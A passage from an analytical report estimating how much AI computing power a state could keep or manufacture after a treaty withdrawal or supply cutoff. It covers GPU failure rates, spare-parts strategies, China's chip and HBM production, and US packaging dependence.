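Losing an account can also mean losing the files stored there, though files are much easier to save than computing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and downloads in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, might be ten times larger and take a couple of hours. Twenty trillion tokens of text (a token is roughly a short word) would take less than a day, but ten petabytes of video would take three months. A laboratory with months of notice could copy nearly all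 of this to its own country. If it lost the account without warning, it would lose everything added since its last copy, and the foreign operator would still have its model.

A laboratory that has saved a checkpoint still needs a cluster of similar size at home to continue the training run. If that cluster uses Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's, engineers must first adapt the software and check that training still works as it should.

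### How much can go into one project

A national total includes chips that many owners hold in thousands of racks, and China's chips are unusually scattered. According to Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), a research institute linked to the Chinese government counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced by mid-2024, in every region of the country.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of a large Chinese site. Epoch AI measured its cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power it could use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate the chips there. The site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B by this estimate, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100e,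 according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and less than 5% of even ChinaTalk's April count of chips inside China.

Horinger would still be enough to break a strict treaty. At half its peak speed, the rate assumed in the calculations for the MIRI draft, it could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in three months, about 600 times the draft's limit. Pooling chips matters more for a state that wants to match or overtake the frontier.

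Moving chips to one place would help only if there were a building ready for them. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of construction on the shell to full operation, according to Epoch AI. About 76% of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly in use. If the same is true of Horinger's own halls, filling the empty racks with chips like those already there would add about 25,000 H100e.

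ChinaTalk's November figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power inside China could go into frontier training. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable. Rented clusters provide about 1.2 million H100e, a third of the usable total, which leaves about 2.4 million inside China. If that 1.2 million is a fifth of all Chinese computing power, China has about 4.8 million H100e at home, roughly half of it in large enough clusters. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and this inference is rougher still. A cloud cutoff would also remove the better clusters, since the rented ones are much larger than those built with Chinese chips. The three Johor sites average over 200,000 H100e, more than twice as much as Horinger.

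These 2.4 million H100e could not all work on one model, because they include chips from several makers and generations. When a run mixes fast and slow chips, the slow ones tend to hold up the rest. Matching the peak speed of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s, and connecting that many is hardly practical. But H20s have fast memory, so a government could use them to serve existing models and free better chips for training. Huawei's chips use separate software, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. If it is true, a government could run one large training effort on Huawei chips and another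 on Nvidia's during a sprint.

Denain and Wu found that final training runs take up only a small part of research computing, so most work in a sprint does not need a single giant cluster. Laboratories can spread many experiments and much of the synthetic data generation over smaller sites. Scattered chips would limit the largest model a state could train more than they would limit its research.

Commercial use is a political obstacle more than a technical one. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five leading American laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's stock. Much of the rest ran advertising, search, recommendations and cloud services for other companies. The American or Chinese government could requisition some of those chips, but it would have to switch off services that its economy uses, and the chips' owners would lose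 the income that pays to run them.

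## Failure records of chips in use

Some of a state's AI chips fail permanently every year, and after a cutoff the state cannot buy replacements. Operators rarely publish how many chips they lose this way. They more often publish how many times faults interrupt a training run, and a common estimate that 9% of GPUs fail each year comes from one such count. Later records suggest that a well-run data centre with spare parts and vendor support permanently loses fewer than 9% a year.

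### Where the 9% figure comes from

Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), covers 54 days of that training, during which unexpected problems stopped the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, including 58.7% to GPU problems.

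A press account, 3DTested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and the links between them, and 72 to HBM. That makes 220 failures among 16,384 GPUs in 54 days, or 1.3%, which is about 9% a year. The figure of 148 may be wrong, because the article also gives it as 30.1% of all 419 interruptions, which would be only 126. Using 126 lowers the annual rate to about 8%.

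Neither rate is a count of dead chips. The GPUs in such a run work in step, so a brief fault in one can stop all the others, but a reset or restart often fixes the fault. One bad machine can also cause several interruptions before engineers find it. In a later Meta run, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

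That later run used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. HBM caused 22.9% of them and faulty GPU processors 7.4%. If each server held eight GPUs, the method that produced the 9% figure gives about 3% a year for this run. Almost all of the improvement came from the processors, whose rate fell from about 6% to under 1%, while the rate for HBM fell from 3% to 2.4%. Meta credits fixes for particular faults and stricter removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Much of the original 9% was therefore avoidable, although some of the removed GPUs may have been permanent losses that the newer count leaves out.

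Salpekar and colleagues also report that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. At the per-GPU rate of the 32,000-GPU run, a cluster that size would have one about every 50 minutes. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless larger clusters have more failures per GPU, which would be a disadvantage for a state that put its best chips into one run.

### Other fleets, from Titan to Blackwell

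*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) studies two Meta clusters that ran research jobs of many sizes. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) compares A100s with the newer H100s on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses when each of Titan's GPUs first failed, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that together they ran for over 100,000 GPU-years.

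The table converts each record to a yearly rate, assuming eight GPUs in each Meta server.

| Fleet | Period | What counts as a failure | Failures per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruption | 17 |
| Later Meta run, about 32,000 GPUs | About 10 weeks (inferred) | Unexpected interruption | 10 |
| Meta general research cluster, 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Infrastructure fault that ended a large job | 30 |
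| Meta vision research cluster, 8,000 A100s | 11 months | Infrastructure fault that ended a large job | 11 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | Memory error the chip could not correct | 3 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | Memory error the chip could not correct | 10 |
| Titan, 19,319 GPUs | About 6 years | A GPU's first serious memory error or loss of contact with its server | 4 |

Differing definitions of failure explain much of the spread, but the two research clusters share a definition and a design, and one still failed nearly three times as often as the other. Technicians also replaced its GPUs at about three times the rate, so the difference was not limited to brief interruptions. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may have caused the extra failures. A breakout sprint would also work its chips hard, so the vision cluster's lower failure rate is probably too optimistic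 an estimate for one.

Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its A100s. Cui and colleagues think this is because the H100s have larger memories, but the comparison uses only 24 errors from the H100s' first months of service. Other parts of the H100s did much better than the A100s' did. The A100s had 1,922 errors in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in a server, and the H100s had none. *TrainMover* (2024) cites production data in which H100s ran twice as long as A100s between failures of all kinds, so the newer chip may well be more reliable overall despite its memory errors.

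There is less evidence on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports reliability problems in a Blackwell system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack, including downtime from the backplane that connects them. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) follows 504 Blackwell GPUs for 55 days, or only 76 GPU-years. The expected number of permanent failures over that period is about two at 3% annual attrition and seven at 9%, too few to tell the rates apart with confidence.

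Comparable figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are hard to find, but a partial producer should expect a difficult start with any new accelerator. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on accelerators early in their life, reports that only 86.3% of them were available in the first month. Engineers automated fault detection and isolation, which raised availability to 98.3% by the last month of the project.

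### When Titan ran out of replacement GPUs

Titan's operators faced something close to a parts cutoff. Its GPUs began to fail more often in late 2015, about three years into service, mostly because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the laboratory had replaced about 8,500 of the 18,688 GPUs by early 2017. It could not replace them all because Nvidia no longer made the part, so it replaced the ones Nvidia had identified as most likely to fail.

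Titan kept running until 2019. Its operators replaced many GPUs before they failed, so fewer than 8,500 chips actually died. But the operators had a supplier that could replace nearly half the machine's GPUs, and they had the manufacturer's analysis of the defect. A withdrawing state would have neither. If most of its stock were a single Nvidia model with a similar flaw, it could see low attrition for several years and then lose a large share of its computing power within a year or two.

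### Which parts fail, and which would run out

HBM is the part most likely to limit how long a stock of chips lasts. When a row of memory cells goes bad, Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can switch to a spare row at the next reset, but each chip has a limited number of spare rows. On Delta, this repair worked all 34 times that A100s needed it, but failed in 8 of 24 cases on H100s. If each failure was on a different chip, about 3% of the H100s were affected per year. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so a technician cannot simply swap it out, and a GPU whose memory is beyond repair is usually lost.

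Heat damages chips and their connections. Metal expands and contracts as a GPU warms and cools, which can loosen its contact with the server until the server no longer detects it. Pushing the board back into its socket may fix this. In the Titan supercomputer, GPUs at the top of a cabinet were less likely to survive than those at the bottom.

Network faults are common in large clusters because there are so many links. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average, which would have its first link failure in under half an hour. Actual links seem to last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 links would need fewer than 700 repairs a year, many of which would involve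 replacing an optical transceiver or cable. A state that prepared before leaving the treaty could store several years' supply of these parts in a warehouse.

A state can more easily make power supplies and cooling equipment itself or adapt them from other uses. Power faults caused most of the server failures reported in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the data centre provider promptly fixed them. Cooling faults caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU run.

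A state that imported its chips and stored no spares would probably run short first of the boards that only its chip vendor supplies, such as the NVSwitches that connect the GPUs within a server. Failed NVSwitches caused most of the NVLink faults in the Beam project. One failed switch can idle eight working GPUs, or more in a Blackwell rack, so a shortage of switches could at first reduce the state's computing power more than failures of the GPUs themselves.

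### Making the stock last

Laboratories already keep spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes keeping four spare servers for the 60 in use and having hardware trouble almost every week. Cui and colleagues calculate that a large job needs 5% extra capacity to be available 99.9% of the time. These reserves cover servers away for repair, so they run out if the servers don't come back. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers and none returned, a reserve like K2's would last between six weeks and a little over three months.

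Operators can save most of the chips in broken servers by stripping some of the servers for parts, as Russian airlines have done with aircraft. Suppose 100 eight-GPU servers each have one dead GPU. Retiring all 100 would waste 700 working GPUs. If operators instead took apart 13 of the servers, they would have 91 good GPUs, enough to repair the other 87. They would also gain 13 sets of spare fans, power supplies, drives and network cards. This works best when the servers are identical. China's smuggled chips would be harder to reuse this way because they are of mixed models and scattered among many owners.

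Running chips more slowly reduces heat and probably makes them last longer, but it makes little sense over a short period. At 9% annual attrition, a stock of chips does about 9% less work over two years than it would without failures. Slowing every chip by 10% would reduce the work done by more than that, even if it prevented every failure. Over five years the loss from attrition is about 20%, so a modest slowdown could be worthwhile if it greatly reduced failures.

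Checkpoints protect a cluster's work, but not its chips. The best interval between them is roughly √(2wM), where w is the time needed to write a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. For 16,384 GPUs that fail as often as those in Meta's general research cluster, M is about 108 minutes, so if a checkpoint takes five minutes to write, the cluster should save one about every 33 minutes. With a five-minute restart after each failure, a formula from Kokolis and colleagues implies that the cluster would spend about 70% of its time on useful training, or about 57% if failures became twice as common.

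Better software can make up much of this loss. Meta kept useful training time above 90% in the Llama 3 run, partly by shortening restarts and checkpoints. Salpekar and colleagues raised the share of useful training time for 100,000 GPUs from 44% to 80% by restarting only the group that contained the fault while the others carried on. A state whose engineers could build such a system could keep using an unreliable cluster for longer.

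### Losing the vendor

Some faults need a driver or firmware update that only the supplier can easily provide. In late 2023 a driver bug was the main cause of job failures in Meta's general research cluster. Another bug made the small processor that manages each GPU stop responding until a driver patch fixed it. In the 32,000-GPU run, faulty firmware locked storage drives so that servers could no longer write to them.

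A state could avoid some of these problems by keeping a stable software version, since updates can introduce new bugs. An update caused the unresponsive processors in Meta's cluster. But new training methods can expose old bugs, and outsiders would have trouble fixing those in Nvidia's driver because it is proprietary. The Beam team found that a bug in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, left jobs hanging after a network card failed. A state's own engineers could fix that kind of bug more easily because NCCL's source code is public.

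Vendors also diagnose and repair hardware under warranty. A state could train technicians to replace boards and trace common faults, but they would lack Nvidia's internal test tools and its failure data from other customers. Losing this support would matter more in the second or third year than in the first months, when there would still be spares to swap in.

### Physical life and accounting life

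Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost over too many years for chips with a two- to three-year product cycle. The companies disagree about how long the period should be. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened its period from six years to five for some servers, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

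The dispute is mostly about how long a chip can earn enough to justify its cost once better chips are on sale, which hardly matters to a state that cannot buy them. Titan's components were seven years old when it closed, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019), and it was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world. Accounting periods are therefore a poor guide to when a withdrawing state would run out of working chips.

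### How much of a stock would remain

If a constant share a of the chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − a)^t.

| Yearly attrition | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 9% | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 15% | 85% | 61% | 44% |

Meta's later run makes a 3% rate plausible for a state with good engineers and plenty of spares. The 15% rate is a guess for a state that works its chips hard, has few spare parts and loses whole servers to minor faults. Even at that rate, the state would still have most of its chips after three years, and it would fall behind other states mainly because they were buying new ones.

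Algorithms would have to improve by about 3% a year at the lowest loss rate, 10% at the middle rate and 18% at the highest to keep effective compute constant. The five-year figures are the least certain, because a defect like the one in Titan's resistors may not show up until after several years of use.

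## Estimates of what states could still manufacture

A state that began with 4.8 million H100e, roughly what China might keep, would have to make about 430,000 H100e a year to hold its stock steady at 9% annual attrition, or about 145,000 at 3%. China's own factories could probably make 145,000 a year, but whether they could make 430,000 depends mostly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The United States has better chip factories than China but makes no high-bandwidth memory, so once its stored memory ran out, it might finish almost no new accelerators for a couple of years.

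### Printing fine circuits with older machines

Chipmakers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres. The name no longer matches any dimension on the chip, and a smaller number just means more transistors in the same area (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*). SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR on a process named N+3, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places in the 7-nanometre class. SMIC's DUV machines are immersion machines, which shine light through a thin layer of water to sharpen the image.

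A standard formula gives the finest lines that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) is a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25. Immersion machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so even a perfect exposure cannot print a pitch below about 72 nanometres. The finest wiring in TSMC's 5-nanometre process has a pitch of 28 nanometres.

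Fabs get past this limit with quadruple patterning. They print lines at four times the spacing they want and coat them with a thin film. Then they etch away everything except the film on the sides of each line, which leaves two narrow lines in place of one. Repeating the process turns the two into four. For a final pitch of 28 nanometres, the machine only has to print a pitch of 112 nanometres, which puts k₁ at a comfortable 0.39. SemiAnalysis concludes from this calculation that a state could reach the 5-nanometre class without EUV, at a higher cost.

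Part of that cost comes from a lower yield, meaning that a smaller share of dies work. Further exposures have to cut the lines into the right shapes, and each must align precisely with the pattern below. If a wafer goes through 40 such steps, 67% of its dies survive when each step spoils 1% of them, but only 30% survive when each spoils 3%. SMIC does not publish its yields, but Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7-nanometre process gives far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's.

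Some industry experts are more doubtful than SemiAnalysis. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, the head of South Korea's chip industry association calls EUV effectively indispensable below 7 nanometres, and another industry official says the economics of multiple exposures "simply don't work". Both are talking about companies that have to make a profit. A government in a breakout sprint could pay for many spoiled dies, but after a cutoff it could not easily replace the machine time used to make them.

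### Huawei's plans for 2026

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. About half would be from the new Ascend 950 series. These figures are plans insiders described in July, and no one has published a count of deliveries.

It is also unclear whether the 1.5 million counts finished accelerators or dies. Bloomberg had earlier reported, according to MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies, so the two reports may describe much the same output in different units. Epoch AI's figures for the Horinger data centre imply that one 910C is equivalent to about 0.74 H100e. At that speed,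 1.5 million finished accelerators would equal about 1.1 million H100e, while 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 accelerators, or about 550,000 H100e.

Other Chinese designers add to Huawei's output. If Huawei still accounts for about three-quarters of the total, as it did in ChinaTalk's April count, China would produce between 0.7 and 1.5 million H100e in 2026, enough to more than offset even 9% attrition. But these accelerators use a lot of foreign memory, and a complete cutoff would end that supply.

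SMIC's factories could probably make more dies than Huawei plans to use. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 dies of 600 square millimetres. Making 1.6 million good dies a year would take about 5,000 wafers a month at a 30% yield, or about 15,000 at a 10% yield. World Journal gives China's output of advanced wafers in 2025 as about 30,000 a month. Not all of those wafers could be used for these dies. Phone chips compete for the same production lines, and the figure may include less advanced processes, since Tom's Hardware gives a similar one, 30,000 to 50,000, for all processes at 22 nanometres or finer.

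Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, sees fab capacity as the main constraint on Chinese AI chips. He told investors that the shortage of advanced capacity would hold them back from 2026 to 2028 and ease considerably within about five years. China's chipmakers plan to raise advanced output to more than 500,000 wafers a month by 2030. After a cutoff, they could expand only with the chipmaking machines they already had or could get domestically.

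Huawei's chip design is ahead of its manufacturing. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up.

### CXMT and the memory shortage

An HBM stack has three main parts: the memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that joins them (Zakaria 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*). CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has trouble with all three. In late 2025, Zakaria estimated that CXMT's HBM was more than two generations behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

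CXMT had hoped to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but in April it was still ordering materials only in sample quantities, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. By October it was preparing limited production of the next version, HBM3E. Only 20% to 30% of its output worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of Reuters' sources said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

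Stacking magnifies small differences in quality, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If all the losses came from joining eight layers, a 70% yield would mean that each layer succeeded about 96% of the time, and a 25% yield would mean 84%. That difference would give SK Hynix nearly three times as many good stacks as CXMT from the same number of attempts. CXMT could achieve the same increase without new machines if its engineers learned to make each layer more reliably.

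Alibaba's chip division and Cambricon are testing CXMT's HBM3E memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. A Counterpoint analyst called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale" in Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company made HBM in volume, according to *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells accelerators with Huawei-branded HBM but does not name the memory's manufacturer.

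The United States restricted sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, so Chinese chipmakers have been buying it through unofficial channels at up to several times the normal price. In September 2026 they passed some of that cost on. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei raised the price of its forthcoming Ascend 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and Cambricon raised the expected price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. TechCentral.ie reports that older chips also became more expensive, with the 910C rising from 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 and the 950PR from 60,000 to more than 80,000.

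Decisions by two companies suggest a specifically Chinese shortage. The designer Iluvatar CoreX gave ByteDance chips that it had meant to use itself, and CXMT started production when most of its stacks were failing, which makes little commercial sense unless customers are desperate. Higher prices also point to a Chinese shortage, but alone they would be weak evidence, because memory was scarce everywhere and demand for Huawei's chips was strong.

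### Die banks and stored memory

A state can prepare for a memory cutoff by storing HBM, finished dies or both. If an accelerator needs d dies and h memory stacks, then D stored dies and H stored stacks are enough for at most the smaller of D/d and H/h accelerators. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU takes two dies and eight stacks. A state with 1.6 million dies for a chip built that way would need 6.4 million stacks to use them all. With one million, it could finish 125,000 accelerators, leaving 1.35 million dies unused.

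HBM stacks would take up little space in a stockpile. Each is about a centimetre square and less than a millimetre thick, so 6.4 million of them, without packaging, would fit in a cubic metre. Buying them during a worldwide shortage would be harder, but a government that planned to leave a treaty could spend the notice period outbidding other buyers.

There is little public evidence about China's die banks, and neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many dies are in stock. The Bloomberg figures for Huawei's output in 2025 and 2026 include dies already in stock, so they overstate what its suppliers can make in a year. Huawei has stockpiled chips ahead of sanctions before, and it has very likely done the same with memory.

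Once the stored and smuggled memory ran out, China would depend on CXMT's production, which Epoch AI expects to limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Nvidia sells half to two-thirds of the roughly 30 million H100e that the world adds in 2026, Huawei could make 150,000 to 200,000 H100e a year. That would be just enough to replace China's losses at 3% attrition, but its stock would shrink at 9%.

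### A forecast for 2026 and what arrived

In one forecast from early 2026, China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year. The 90% range ran from 150,000 to 600,000, which shows how hard China's supply is to predict even a year ahead. About 60% of the computing power would come from legally imported Nvidia H200s and about 25% from Huawei Ascends made in China. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends made illegally abroad through front companies.

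Most of the H200s did not arrive. The United States issued export licences, but customs disputes and American conditions on the chips' use blocked deliveries, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. Chinese officials also told companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that the company's share of China's AI accelerator market had fallen to zero. These reports predate the end of the year, so late deliveries could still change this.

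By contrast, the forecast probably underestimated Huawei's output. It implied about 80,000 B300-equivalents of Chinese-made Ascends. World Journal reports that Nvidia's best chip has about four times the computing power of Huawei's best. If that comparison is between the B300 and the Ascend 950, then 750,000 Ascend 950s would equal nearly 190,000 B300s, before counting any older models. The year's total might therefore still fall within the forecast range, even though the largest source of supply almost disappeared. The forecast correctly predicted that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei's output more than a shortage of dies.

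### Chip factories without foreign engineers

The estimates above depend on SMIC and CXMT keeping their machines running. The proposed MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill introduced in April 2026, could make that harder. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It would also restrict servicing, spare parts and technical support for tools already installed at SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC.

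A US bill restricting China's access to chipmaking tools would require suppliers to get licences for repairs and even software updates, which American officials would normally refuse (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Senate version gives allies 150 days to adopt similar rules, extendable by up to 90, so Chinese fabs could have as long as eight months to stock up on parts even if Congress passed it. As of late November, its sponsors expected to attach it to the annual defence bill, while the Dutch foreign minister said his government was trying to stop it.

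ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this because most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, hired locally by the toolmakers or by subcontractors, and fabs could hire them at higher pay.

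The best evidence for that view is that SMIC has brought a newer process into production and expanded its output, even though American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are already banned from servicing China's advanced fabs. This is only a partial test, because Chinese companies make fairly good substitutes for American etching and deposition tools, which carve and coat the wafer, but are much further behind in lithography. ASML is also still allowed to do basic maintenance on its lithography machines in China, though not major upgrades, according to Tom's Hardware.

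Parts are probably a bigger problem than labour. A DUV machine's laser wears out with use, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton supply the replacements. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply them too. Unauthorised vendors also sell copies of other parts, and Chinese fabs have been rebuilding older ASML machines with grey-market components to prepare for a servicing ban, as Tom's Hardware reports.

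China may also have many machines to strip for parts. An immersion machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour, runs 70% of the time and has to expose each wafer 40 times can finish about 2,500 wafers a month. At that rate, a dozen machines could handle the 30,000 advanced wafers that China made each month in 2025. If each wafer needed three times as many exposures, the fabs would need 36 machines. More than 300 ASML DUV machines are thought to be running in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Many are probably too old or too imprecise for advanced chips, and some of their parts won't fit newer models. Still, a government that put AI ahead of chips for cars and household electronics could strip many of them for parts to keep a few dozen running.

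In 2024, Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected fabs to fight "a sort of rearguard action" as their machines slowly degraded, according to PC Gamer's *The US seeks not just to block China's access*. Total output depends heavily on the rate of decline. If output fell steadily to zero over one year, a fab would produce half a year's normal output. If it fell by 20% a year, the fab would produce about 2.2 years' worth in the first three years. Neither rate is based on measurements, but the locally hired engineers and the experience with American tools make the slower decline more likely.

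Some materials could run out sooner. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on a wafer, usually keeps for months rather than years, so a fab cannot stockpile it the way it could stockpile spare lenses. Japan is a leading supplier and has restricted exports of some chipmaking materials since 2023. If Chinese photoresist is good enough only for coarser layers, losing the Japanese product could stop advanced production even while every machine still worked. Without public figures on China's stocks, it is hard to say how serious this possible weakness is.

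Losing design software would have little effect on a sprint of two or three years, but it would matter later. A fab that already has the masks for the Ascend 950, the plates that carry its circuit pattern, can keep printing the chip without new software. Designers need the software to create new chips and to make revisions that improve yield. They could keep running installed copies, breaking the licences if necessary, but would miss the updates that adapt the tools to newer processes.

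### China's own lithography machines

According to reports in July 2026, a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. James (2026), in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*, writes that it was due to deliver about five that year, to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, and about 20 in 2027. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast commercial-scale Chinese production for the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That forecast now looks too pessimistic, though 20 machines a year may not yet count as commercial scale, given that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025.

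Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume Chinese production in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Even a small number of machines could help after a cutoff. 25 Chinese machines could process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month, twice China's output in 2025, if they worked as well as the imagined ASML machine above, but they almost certainly won't. They trail ASML's machines in performance and reliability and depend on critical foreign parts, mostly from Japan, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. A coalition that included Japan might therefore be able to stop their production too.

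Chinese EUV machines are much further off. A secret laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, built partly from components of older ASML machines bought second-hand. It generates EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters described it. Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government is aiming for the first chips in 2028, but that people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. One obstacle is the mirrors, which ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss. Zeiss takes months to make and align them.

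The EUV light source is another obstacle. In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex demonstrated a prototype with an output of just over 15 watts and said it would need three to five more years to bring it to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Exposure time depends on how much light reaches the wafer, so a 15-watt source would expose wafers at about 6% of the speed of a 250-watt source. The real gap is probably wider, because Langdao appears to measure its light before the losses in the collecting mirrors.

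UBS compared patents and concluded that China's lithography programme was about where ASML's was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Patents are an imperfect guide to a secret project that hired former ASML engineers and copied existing machines, and China has already beaten one recent forecast for DUV. But even if the first chips came out in 2028, a fab would need years to raise yields and install enough machines, so a state starting a sprint in the next few years should expect nothing from EUV.

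### The United States without Taiwan and South Korea

Unlike China, the United States makes plenty of advanced dies but lacks the capacity to package them. TSMC makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies in volume near Phoenix, Arizona. Intel has its own leading-edge fab nearby, and an Intel executive says it can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, which would exceed China's entire 2025 output of advanced wafers. But TSMC sends every chip from its American fabs to Taiwan for packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

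No American plant makes or packages HBM. All of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron's fabs in Taiwan and Japan. Micron is based in Idaho, but that would not help the United States much if the governments hosting its fabs joined the cutoff. The substrates that connect the finished package to the circuit board come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

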